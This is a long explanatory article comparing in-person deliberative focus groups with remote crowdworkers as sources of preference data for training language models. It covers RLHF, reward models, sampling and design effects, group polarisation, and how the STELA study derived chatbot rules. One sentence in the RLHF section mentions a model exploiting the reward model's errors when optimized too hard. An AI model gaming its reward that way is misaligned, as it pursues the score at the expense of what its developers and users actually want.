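# In-person deliberative focus groups and remote crowdworkers as sources of AI preference data

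## What the two methods are and where they differ

Preference data are records of how people score AI answers, which ones they prefer, or what rules they want a model to follow. Developers use these records to train and test large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. One way to collect them is to pay crowdworkers, who sign up for tasks on an online platform and usually work alone. Another is to convene deliberative focus groups, small moderated groups whose members discuss the same material, explain their reasoning to each other, and may change their minds.

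The two methods produce very different records of the same chatbot answer. In *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) showed participants a conversation in which a user asks what a computer science PhD at Berkeley costs and whether someone from a rural part of Southeast Asia can apply for a scholarship. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible. When the user then mentions five years of work as a software engineer, the chatbot reverses itself, saying that because of this experience the user no longer counts as underprivileged.

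A crowdworker typically sees two answers side by side and chooses between them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, participants compared two responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and could add a note. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers drag a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and stored its position as a number from 1 to 100. Both studies mainly recorded one number per judgement, sometimes with a comment.

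The focus groups produced a fuller record. Each participant first privately rated how appropriate the conversation was, on a seven-point scale, and wrote down a reason. Groups of four to six then discussed it with a moderator, and each person privately rated it again. The first rating is a raw preference, given alone, and the second is a considered preference, given after hearing information and other people's reasons. One participant in the Southeast Asian groups said the chatbot should have admitted that it could not judge the case and sent the user to someone who could. Bergman and colleagues drafted rules from remarks like this, including one that a chatbot should not assume a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated them. The researchers worded the rules themselves, but outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said.

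### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers use most preference data in the form of scores and choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, they tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

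*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this procedure, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the first step and ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt for the second. Ranking yields many comparisons for little extra reading, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. In the third step, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because optimizing too hard for the reward score can lead the model to exploit the reward model's errors.

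The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a number r, the reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose answer A sends the scholarship applicant to the university's financial aid office, and answer B is the chatbot's flat refusal. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

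Much of the information about people's preferences is lost in this process. Raters may mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that developers often reduce this to a simple choice before training. The formula also can't distinguish a population in which everybody leans mildly towards A from one in which 73% firmly want A and 27% firmly want B. Both fit a probability of 0.73, but a developer might want to treat them quite differently.

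The reward model can only predict the preferences of the people who supplied the data, in the setting where they supplied them. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of their contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. They had also aligned it to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model, because their prompts determined much of the training data, and the customer waitlist had begun with OpenAI employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences. To save money, they had only one contractor rate most comparisons, which made it hard to see where contractors disagreed.

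Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that, in data work in general, annotators supply the judgements but managers and clients often decide which values take priority. This applies to focus groups too. Bergman's team chose the conversations, helped to write the moderator's guide and drafted the rules.

RLHF has since become one of several training stages, and language models now produce much of the feedback that people used to give. But according to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. Not all of these workers are crowdworkers in the strict sense. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes large companies that employ full-time annotators and also ask ordinary users to click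 on the better of two answers.

### Written rules as the other route

People can also convey their judgement to a model through a constitution, or ruleset, which is a written list of principles used to train the model or to guide the people who rate it. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a few dozen sentences of principles and a language model applies them many thousands of times. The model first uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers. It then uses a principle to pick the better of two answers, and these choices replace human comparisons in RLHF.

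The principles can come from outside the company. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's own principles, and it performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

Crowdworkers' judgments can inform constitutions, as focus groups' do, as well as train reward models. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to a prompt and explained their ranking. Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that those participants wrote and rated from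 −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). For a question about universal basic income, one criterion with a negative rating was that the model hints that poorer people are lazy.

So a developer can get reasons and rules from people who never meet, but those people do not hear each other. In *CoVal*, participants rated the criteria they wrote but never saw one another's. OpenAI acknowledged that participants had judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles, and said that future methods would need more time for deliberation.

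Focus group scores like those from Bergman's participants could in principle be used to train a reward model, but there are too few of them. Forty-four people rating at most nine conversations each produce fewer than 400 ratings per round, while the InstructGPT reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, each with several ranked answers.

### Discussion and recruitment

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines deliberation as weighing evidence and considering a wide range of perspectives in pursuit of common ground. It distinguishes this from debate, where people try to win, and from bargaining, where they trade concessions. Dialogue seeks mutual understanding rather than a decision, and in "opinion giving" people state their views without first having to learn or listen. By these definitions, a lone rating is closest to opinion giving, and a focus group is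 often closer to dialogue than to deliberation. Bergman's participants did not have to agree, and each gave a separate rating at the end. "Deliberative" in "deliberative focus group" therefore means only that people exchange reasons and have a chance to change their minds.

A survey puts the same questions to many people separately, usually to estimate how common each answer is. *Using Qualitative Methods to Understand the Interconnections Between Cities and Health* points out that individual accounts in a focus group are not independent of each other or of the group, so counting them as separate votes is risky. A focus group also differs somewhat from a group interview, in which the facilitator questions respondents one by one. In a group discussion, according to *Quality indicators for learner-centered postgraduate medical e-learning*, participants talk to each other and the moderator only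 keeps them on topic. The terms are used loosely, and *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* calls focus groups "group interviews". It gives their usual size as six to eight people, while *Data collection methods in qualitative research* gives six to twelve.

A citizens' assembly is larger and more formal than a focus group. It has between 35 and 200 members, according to *Quality standards for citizens' assemblies*, and it develops recommendations for a public authority. FIDE North America's *Citizens' Assemblies* (2024) lists time, information, accountability and selection by lottery among the defining principles of these assemblies. A focus group convened by an AI company normally has no mandate to advise a public authority, and its organisers may do what they like with the result.

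The methods also draw on different ways of choosing people.

- **Purposive sampling** means choosing participants because they have a characteristic the study is about. Bergman's team recruited women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants in the United States in this way. The researchers behind *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026) used community connections and a widely shared social media post to find LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, who then evaluated a chatbot in groups of two or three.
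- **A quota sample** is one that researchers fill until its shares of, say, age and gender match set targets. Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender.
- **Selection by lottery** has two stages in the OECD's description. A public authority sends invitations to a very large number of people chosen at random, and then draws members by lot from those who volunteer, so that the final body broadly resembles the public.

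A quota sample from an online platform can match the population on the traits that have quotas and still differ from it on all others, because people who never joined the platform cannot be selected. A lottery can invite those people, though they may decline. Purposive sampling has the advantage that a focus group can be made up entirely of people from a group too small to show up in a general sample, but it does not aim to represent the population.

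### Three differences that usually travel together

In-person focus groups and remote crowdwork differ in three ways: whether people discuss or rate alone, whether they take part in person or online, and whether researchers select them for the study or draw on a standing online pool. These choices can also be combined in other ways.

The contractors for InstructGPT rated alone and remotely, but they had passed a screening test for sensitivity to different demographic groups and to harmful content, so their recruitment was closer to a focus group's than to that of an open crowdwork task. Crowdworkers can also hold discussions. For *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), researchers recruited British participants through Prolific, the platform Kirk's team used, and placed them in discussion groups. The final samples, of 1,786 and 2,611 people, included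 only groups of four or more. The study examined the range of arguments people raised, not their preferences between AI answers, but it shows that people recruited online can hold discussions at a scale no focus-group project approaches.

In-person sessions do not always involve deliberation. *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at which 35 residents tried out a community chatbot for older adults. The programme consisted of an introduction, a demonstration and hands-on tasks, with surveys before and after.

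| Study | Discussion | Venue | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | None; each person rates alone | Online | Standing pool, with quotas |
| Ouyang and colleagues | None between raters as part of the task | Online | Contractors selected by a screening test |
| *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* | Groups of four or more | Online | Standing pool, without demographic balancing |
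| Bergman and colleagues | Moderated groups of four to six | Online, by video | Purposive, through a vendor |
| *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* | Demonstration, tasks and surveys | In a room | Residents of one community |

*STELA*, the best-known deliberative study of chatbot rules, held its discussions by video, and participants went by two letters instead of their names. Its findings are relevant to discussion and purposive recruitment, but they are not evidence that meeting in person improves anything.

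### What kinds of evidence exist

No known study has compared how an in-person deliberative group and a set of remote crowdworkers judge the same AI answers. The comparison has to rest on indirect evidence, and each kind covers only part of it. Focus-group studies of chatbots show what reasons and rules selected people produce, but they generally lack a matched set of people rating alone. Large datasets of remote ratings show how preferences vary across thousands of judgements, but they include no group discussion for comparison. Experiments on group discussion come closer to isolating its effect, as do deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a representative sample before and after its members receive briefings and talk in small groups. These experiments and polls mostly concern subjects other than AI answers. Studies that run focus groups both in person and online isolate the effect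 of the venue, and research on online panels tests whether remote respondents pay attention and answer for themselves.

In Bergman's sessions, participants rated the same conversation before and after a discussion. Between the two ratings, the moderator also explained how chatbots work and answered questions. A changed score could reflect that explanation, the other participants' arguments, or simply a second look at the conversation. Separating these effects would require a comparison group that heard the same explanation and rated twice without a discussion.

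## What theory predicts about independent and discussed judgements

Political theorists and statisticians have long argued about whether people should discuss a question before judging it. The argument against discussion is mostly mathematical. When people make different mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote or an average, but discussion can lead everyone to make the same mistake. The argument for discussion is that people often have no real opinion on a question they have never considered, so measuring their first answer precisely is of little use.

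### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for independence in 1785. His theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of picking the correct option, that this chance is above one half, and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these conditions, among groups of odd size (which avoid ties), a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

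Suppose five raters independently compare two AI answers, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. With 101 raters, this rises to about 98%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right in about 2% of cases.

In theory, a developer could get excellent judgements from many mediocre raters if those judgements were independent. Keeping raters apart is not enough to ensure this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another still share evidence, language and concepts, which makes their errors similar. Crowdworkers who never meet read the same two answers under the same instructions, so a confident false sentence that fools one of them will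 probably fool others.

Suppose instead that three quarters of the comparisons in the example are easy, and each rater gets them right 70% of the time. The other quarter are misleading, and each rater gets only 30% of them right. Average accuracy is still 60%, but a majority of 101 raters is now almost always right on the easy comparisons and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right 75% of the time instead of 98%. Hiring more raters does not help, because a majority vote cannot correct for misleading evidence that all the raters share.

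Discussion creates more common causes, since people pass on what they know. It can also make each person more likely to be right, and the improvement need not be large to make up for the lost independence. If 35 people who are each right 60% of the time vote alone, their majority is right about 89% of the time. If they instead talk in seven groups of five, and discussion destroys independence completely, every group ends up unanimous and there are effectively only seven votes. The seven groups do as well as the 35 lone voters if each group is right about 71% of the time, and a majority of five people voting without discussion would already be right 68% of the time.

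According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation should usually improve judgement, though groups can also spread misleading evidence or follow a bad opinion leader. Experiments on social influence have given mixed results. On factual questions, however, averaging the estimates agreed by small groups has been more accurate than using large crowds of people who answer independently, according to *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026).

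### Questions without a correct answer

These predictions assume that the question has a correct answer. In the scholarship conversation that Bergman's participants rated, there is a correct answer about whether five years of work as a software engineer disqualifies an applicant. It is much less clear that there is one about whether a chatbot should ever guess at a user's background. Philosophers dispute whether moral judgements can be correct at all. Condorcet's theorem requires only that some standard of correctness exist before the vote, and it doesn't specify which standard to use.

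A single rating often mixes facts and values. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who compares AI answers to a user in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive, so she prefers whichever answer she predicts will help. She has no medical training, so her prediction may be wrong. Condorcet's reasoning could apply to her prediction if people like her are right more often than not, but it doesn't address whether she is right to want the user to survive.

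Konya and colleagues tried to separate the setting of objectives from the writing of rules for meeting them. For each of three kinds of mental health query, about 600 members of the US public helped to set objectives and voted on them, and seven experts refined the objectives and wrote the rules. Public support for the sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%, compared with 76% for a mental health policy from an earlier process. The researchers suspect that the separation explains the difference. But they also dropped any objective with 75% support or less, and people may find it easier to endorse a broad aim than a policy that sets out how to achieve it.

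Votes can still be useful where people want different things. If each person votes for what suits them, and usually knows what that is, the majority tends to choose what suits most people. But vote counts don't measure how much each person cares, and reward models trained on simple choices have the same weakness.

For value questions, the main advantage of independent ratings is statistical. Even if no answer is correct, a sample can estimate a population's average view, and the estimate is less precise when the ratings are correlated.

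### What correlation costs

Suppose n people sit in groups of m. Each rating has variance σ², any two ratings from the same group have correlation ρ, and ratings from different groups are uncorrelated. The variance of one group's total is mσ² from the individual ratings plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs within the group. Adding up the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall average:

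Variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which similarity within groups inflates the variance. Dividing the number of people by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent people who would give an equally precise average:

Effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 44 people, the number in Bergman's study, talk in eight groups averaging 5.5 members and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4.5 × 0.2 = 1.9, so they count as about 23 independent people. They would count as 44 if ρ were 0, and as eight if everyone in a group always gave the same rating.

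Adding members to the existing groups is a poor remedy. With ρ = 0.2, eight groups of any size can't provide more information than 40 independent people would. A developer with money for more participants should form more groups.

Statisticians developed the formula for samples and trials in which people come in existing clusters, such as schools. It also applies to discussion groups because people who enter a trial separately can become correlated by interacting in a group, as *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* points out. The correlation ρ is also the share of the total variance that lies between groups, which is how *The mixed model for repeated measures for cluster randomized trials* defines it.

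The value ρ = 0.2 is an assumption, and a high one by the standards of health research. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching delivered at a clinical site or in a training programme, and *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* describes 0.1 as very large. None of these figures comes from people who rated an AI answer minutes after discussing it, and such people's ratings might well be more alike. At ρ = 0.05, the 44 people would count as about 36 independent people.

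### The case for discussion

Precise ratings are useful only if they measure the right thing. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised deliberative polling, argued that ordinary polls often do not. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes such polls as collecting raw opinions that people have neither examined nor justified to others. Fishkin wanted to know what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue.

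He first claims that people often lack settled views, especially on new questions. Before a researcher asked them, few people had an opinion about whether a chatbot should infer a user's social class. They must still give a rating, which may depend on the question's wording or on whatever came to mind. The claim is more plausible for some judgements than for others. People generally know whether an answer is rude or hard to follow, but they are less likely to have a view on when a chatbot should refuse to give medical advice. The claim can be tested by asking people again, since those without settled views should often change their ratings.

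The next step in the argument is that information and reasons improve people's views. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022), which Fishkin co-wrote, calls the attitude a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection their "full-consideration" attitude, and takes it to be the one that best fits their own values and interests. Someone who prefers a chatbot's confident verdict on scholarship eligibility may keep the same values but change their mind about which answer serves them when they learn that the chatbot cannot check the university's rules.

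The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an "ideal speech situation" in which people raise and answer every argument, and everyone weighs the arguments free of coercion, so that only the better argument sways them. No real meeting achieves this, but the ideal is a useful standard because it makes clear that how people come to change their minds matters.

*Change for the Better* identifies a hidden premise, that the opinion changes found in studies of deliberation are improvements. Theorists give reasons why deliberation should improve opinions, but the changes might instead come from social power or a wish to fit in. Comparing scores before and after deliberation does not reveal the cause, and nobody can observe a participant's full-consideration attitude to check whether they have moved towards it. Researchers can only look for indirect signs of improvement, such as whether participants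 learned something or whether their new ratings better match their stated values.

Even if reasons improve people's views, a developer still has to decide whether considered preferences are the better target. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) defend choosing them on the grounds of human agency. They hold that people should be able to choose their own future. Following Thomas Hobbes, they define a person's will as the final preference the person reaches through deliberation and acts on. On this view, a system that optimizes for passing reactions does not serve what people want.

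One objection is that considered preferences are hypothetical. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a deliberative poll reflects the will of an imagined public that is better informed and has deliberated. The people who will use the chatbot have not deliberated, and they may dislike what a well-briefed group has chosen for them. Fishkin's supporters can reply that people often want others to act on the wishes they would have if they were better informed. For example, a patient who asks for a drug would usually want the doctor to consider a side effect the patient doesn't know about.

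I think this reply works best where a preference rests on a mistake about consequences, and much less well for matters of taste.

### Polarisation and unequal standing

In *Deliberative Trouble?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2000) challenged the assumption that discussion improves judgement. He described group polarisation, in which members of a group tend to move, after discussion, to a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. If a group's average rating of a chatbot's refusal is 5 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, discussion would tend to move the average towards 6.

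Sunstein gave two explanations. People want to protect their reputation and self-image, so they adjust their position once they learn where the others stand. A group that leans one way also has more arguments for that side, so its members mostly hear new reasons for what they already believe. The shift tends to be larger when members share a salient identity, and repeated meetings among like-minded people make extreme shifts more likely. This is a concern for anyone who runs focus groups within a single community, as Bergman's team did.

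Polarisation could make an estimate less accurate in two ways. If the whole population leans slightly towards one answer, most groups will move further that way, and the average will overstate the lean however many groups there are. If some groups start slightly above neutral and others slightly below, they will move apart, which raises the correlation within groups and reduces the effective sample size.

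Defenders of deliberation reply that polarisation depends on the setting. Sunstein himself observed that Fishkin's groups do not polarise systematically, and credited the balanced briefing materials. Jachimowicz and Puppe, in *Deliberation in group decisions*, found that deliberation moderated preferences in a game about dividing money. A more extreme view is also not always a worse one. Sunstein thought polarisation had probably helped the antislavery movement. But if a group's view shifts because its members heard only one side, the shift is not evidence that the new view is better.

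The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young raised a different objection, that people do not take part in discussion on equal terms even when everyone is free to speak. Sanders argued that listeners give more credit to people who sound calm and rational, and that privileged people are more likely to have learned to speak that way. She wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to argue a case. Young similarly argued that people can be present and still go unheard because others do not take their way of speaking seriously.

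A moderator can call on quieter people, and a private rating at the end lets people disagree without saying so aloud. These measures help, but a private rating cannot make up for the others never hearing an argument that someone kept to themselves. Unequal speaking is also different from unequal influence, since one person could talk for most of a session and persuade nobody. Luskin and colleagues use the word "domination" only for cases in which a group's average moves towards the initial view of its more advantaged members.

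Another remedy for unequal standing is to let people with less status meet separately. Sunstein saw value in such "enclaves" because views that go unspoken in mixed company can develop there. But he also feared polarisation most in these groups, so he proposed letting enclaves form while making sure that their members also exchange views with people who disagree with them. For AI preference data, this could mean that a community first meets alone and then sends some of its members to a mixed group, though most focus-group budgets would not cover this.

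### Bias against variance

The arguments for independence and for discussion concern different kinds of error. Bias is the gap between what a method measures on average and what the developer wants to know, and variance is the scatter that comes from a limited sample. If the developer wants to know the population's average considered preference, lone raters are biased by the difference between the raw and considered averages, and hiring more of them does not reduce that bias. Discussion groups may avoid it, but their results have more variance because the groups are small and their members' ratings are correlated.

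Suppose people rate an answer on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average it estimates, is 25 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. For 1,500 lone raters, it is about 0.6 points. For the 44 discussants, whose effective sample size is 23, it is about 5.2 points.

The usual way to combine the two kinds of error is to square the bias and add the variance. The discussants then give the better estimate if

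(raw average − considered average)² + 0.6² > 5.2²

which means that the two averages must differ by more than about 5 points. If discussion would move the public from 62 to 60, a developer who wants the considered average should use the lone raters, even though they are answering the wrong question. If it would move the public from 62 to 50, the groups do better.

The threshold depends on the correlation within groups:

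| Within-group correlation (ρ) | Effective size of the 44 | Gap above which the groups do better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 3.7 points |
| 0.05 | 36 | 4.1 points |
| 0.1 | 30 | 4.5 points |
| 0.2 | 23 | 5.2 points |
| 0.4 | 16 | 6.3 points |

Sample size matters more. With ρ = 0.2, a developer would need about 270 people in 49 groups to lower the threshold to 2 points.

The calculation assumes that both samples represent the same population, which is rarely true. Bergman's participants came from four communities in the United States, while crowdworkers are whoever has joined an online platform. Two such samples could differ by 5 points before any discussion. Analysing one community at a time reduces this problem but leaves very few people. If the 44 participants were evenly divided, each community would have 11 members, and its average would have a standard error of about 10 points.

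It also assumes that discussion brings people to their considered preferences without adding a bias of its own. If polarisation pushed the groups' average 4 points too far, the threshold would rise from about 5 points to 6.5. Discussion might also reduce the spread of ratings, which would help the groups. The crowdworkers' 1,500 ratings must come from 1,500 different people. If 100 people gave 15 ratings each, each person's ratings would be correlated, and the design effect formula would apply to them too.

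The choice between independent and discussed judgements depends most on what the developer wants to learn. A developer who wants to know how users will react to an answer on first reading needs the raw average, which people rating alone estimate much better than discussion groups do. If the developer wants ideas for rules instead, a precise average may not be necessary, since one participant can raise a problem that nobody had thought of.

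### Rating before and after discussion

Private ratings before and after discussion, like those in Bergman's study, record both independent and discussed preferences. Researchers can compare the first ratings, made before the group has had any influence, with those of a larger sample of lone raters to see whether the two samples differed from the start. Because the same people give both ratings, the average change between them is not due to a difference in recruitment.

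A group verdict would lose most of the information about individual members' judgements. If eight groups each agree on a score, they produce eight numbers, which don't show who changed their mind or who gave in. Sunstein similarly distinguishes a group's decision from the views its members express anonymously afterwards. Anonymity removes some of the pressure to conform, but it does not correct for a one-sided discussion.

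Paired ratings can also make estimates from the small sample more precise. If people's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the change is about 16 points instead of 25. With the same effective sample of 23, the average change has a standard error of about 3.3 points. A developer could add the average change among the 44 discussants to the raw average from the 1,500 lone raters. This estimate of the considered average would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, compared with 5.2 for the discussants' final ratings alone. The method works only if discussion would have moved the lone raters about as much as it moved the discussants, and it improves precision only if the correlation is above roughly one half.

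## Focus-group studies of how chatbots should answer

Bergman and colleagues collected private ratings before and after each discussion, but their main article on *STELA* reports neither set, so readers cannot tell from it how many people changed their ratings, in which direction, or whether the members of a group ended up closer together. The team did publish 38 rules for chatbots and an account of how it derived them from people's remarks. *STELA* is therefore evidence about the reasons people give in a discussion, but not about how discussion changes their ratings.

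### How the researchers chose the conversations

The team wanted participants to judge speech that could harm their own communities, so it first asked specialists in such speech, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, to list typical themes for each community. These themes included calling Latino people in the United States "illegals" and hinting that Southeast Asian Americans have poor hygiene.

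The researchers turned each theme into a prompt for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained two or three example conversations in which a user steers a chatbot into an inappropriate answer. The model then generated hundreds more, including both the user's and the chatbot's turns. Most prompts used phrases such as "veiled" and "well-meaning but" to elicit subtle cases. The researchers read the results in random order until they had at least one suitable conversation per theme. They rejected conversations that were obviously harmless or severely toxic, and sometimes merged or reworded the ones they kept.

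Borderline cases give people something to discuss, and leaving out the worst material spared participants needless distress. But the difficult conversations were hand-picked, so they don't represent what chatbot users normally see.

Each community had two groups. Members of each group spent about half an hour on initial ratings and written reasons, then discussed six to nine conversations for 90 minutes. A group of five discussing eight conversations would have about 11 minutes for each, or a little over two minutes per person, minus time for the introduction and closing discussion. That is enough to give a reason and respond to someone else's, but not to work through a disagreement. In each community's first session, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to help choose conversations for the second.

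### From remarks to rules

Two of the researchers took notes in the sessions and separately sorted participants' comments into defences of an answer, objections to it, suggestions for a better one, and remarks about the session itself. The researchers drafted rules only from the objections and suggestions. One person's objection could therefore become a rule even if three others had defended the answer.

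One participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean". The researchers turned this into a provisional rule that a chatbot "should not be rude or judgemental towards the user". Even this small step involved interpretation, because the participant was criticising one answer and the rule covers every conversation. The researchers also changed "mean" to "rude", although a polite answer can still be mean.

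The two researchers then compared their lists. If only one of them had found a rule, they kept it, because they wanted to cover as much as possible. Finally, they merged similar rules from different sessions. Their published example of this last step concerns the rule against making assumptions about users, which began as three provisional rules:

- **Latino groups:** the chatbot should not make assumptions about users and their preferences.
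- **Women's groups:** it should not make "too many assumptions" about users or what they want.
- **Southeast Asian groups:** it should not assume the user's preferences.

Under the merged rule, a chatbot should not assume any qualities about the user, such as identity, preferences or intentions, "unless explicitly stated". None of the three provisional rules contains this exception. The merged rule is stricter than the women's version, which allows some assumptions, and broader than the Southeast Asian version, which covers only preferences. For example, a chatbot that explains fractions in very simple language to someone asking about primary school homework is assuming something about that person. The women's version would probably allow this, but the merged rule, read literally, would not.

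Outside experts checked the wording and could catch a misreading, but Bergman and colleagues describe no step in which participants approved the final rules. A second outside review covered safety practice, law and human rights. The researchers left its advice out of the published ruleset because the reviewers were not meant to defer to participants. They report that the expert consultations revealed some tension between community rules and legal or human rights considerations, which a developer using the rules would have to resolve.

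Other teams let votes decide which ideas survive. For the mental health project of Konya and colleagues, about 300 members of the US public first took part in an online dialogue. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then drafted objectives from the participants' statements that had the most "bridging" support. A bridging score measures a statement by its support in the group that likes it least:

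Bridging score = lowest level of support in any group

Suppose that 95% of each of two groups and 30% of a third support one statement, while 60% of each group supports another. If the groups are equally large, the first statement has higher average support, at 73%. But its bridging score is only 30%, compared with 60% for the second statement, so the second wins. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) works with communities to write rules for AI models, and its *Community Models* describes a similar filter. The filter sorts people into opinion groups by their voting patterns and keeps only the principles with high support in every group.

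These filters work in nearly opposite ways. Latino participants in *STELA* wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants, and this became a rule without needing anyone else's support. In a bridging vote, a single opinion group could have blocked it. *STELA*'s approach is better for finding problems that most people would miss, while a vote is better for choosing rules that apply to everyone. But a vote can also remove the concerns that a developer would consult a minority to learn about.

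### The comparison with developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their ruleset with three that developers had written by 2023 for Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2, and Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, and a rule could belong to more than one. The table gives each category's share of the category labels in a ruleset, with the number of labels in brackets.

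| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% (10) | 0% (0) | 4.2% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Helpful | 19.1% (9) | 4.9% (4) | 16.7% (4) | 6.7% (1) |
| Humble | 12.8% (6) | 4.9% (4) | 4.2% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Factual | 10.6% (5) | 2.4% (2) | 8.3% (2) | 6.7% (1) |
| Harmless | 10.6% (5) | 30.5% (25) | 37.5% (9) | 73.3% (11) |
| Honest | 10.6% (5) | 15.9% (13) | 20.8% (5) | 0% (0) |

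"Humble" covers rules against presumption and false certainty. Only Claude's rules mentioned existential risk, and only Claude's and Llama 2's mentioned human rights.

The number of rules in a category is weak evidence of how much people care about it, so the counts don't show that the communities cared more about impartiality than about harm. Someone could care more about a chatbot never encouraging suicide than about everything else combined, and that would still be one rule. The count also depends on how whoever writes the rules divides up the subject. One Llama 2 rule covers weapons, warfare, suicide, self-harm, cutting and eating disorders. Writing it as six rules would raise the number of harmlessness labels from 11 to 16 without changing what the model is allowed to say.

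Merging distorts the shares further, because a rule that came up in all four communities counts only once. Factual rules had 14 of the 99 labels across the communities (about 14%) before merging and 5 of 47 (about 11%) afterwards. Their share fell because every community had asked for accurate information with sources.

The differences between communities are even less reliable. Impartiality has its highest share among the Latino groups, where five rules make up 23.8% of the total. The Southeast Asian groups had six such rules, but these make up only 20% of their total because those groups produced more rules overall.

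The choice of conversations may have mattered most. The researchers had asked the model for veiled stereotypes and removed severely toxic answers, so participants had many chances to object to bias but few to object to blatant abuse. None of the published examples would prompt anyone to think about weapons or existential risk. The developers were writing rules for whatever users might ask. Researchers could test whether the two sides have different priorities by asking developers to write rules from the same conversations, or by showing the communities a much wider range. Bergman and colleagues expect gaps in their ruleset because the groups were small and the conversations were preselected.

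Participants' explanations are more informative than the shares. In one conversation, a chatbot attributed the low number of African Americans in tech to the "digital divide" (unequal access to computers and the internet), which it put down to "socio-economic factors". A participant called the answer "partly correct" but said it ignored the worse services that states provide to black schools. Sparrow's helpfulness rules are mostly about giving relevant, concise answers, but this participant wanted the chatbot to explain the cause, which a longer answer would do better. A numerical rating would have shown only that the participant was dissatisfied.

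### Giving participants more control

Bergman and colleagues say that *STELA* was not fully participatory because participants did not talk to the chatbot themselves, propose rules or control the study's materials. Other researchers have given participants some of that control.

In *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) let 56 people with disabilities question a chatbot in 19 video groups, mostly of three. The moderator began with a prompt such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities completing a task." Participants then took turns leading the conversation, while the others helped word the questions. In one of the chatbot's stories, a man in a wheelchair could not cross a street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. In another, a man without legs became a successful comedian and bought new legs.

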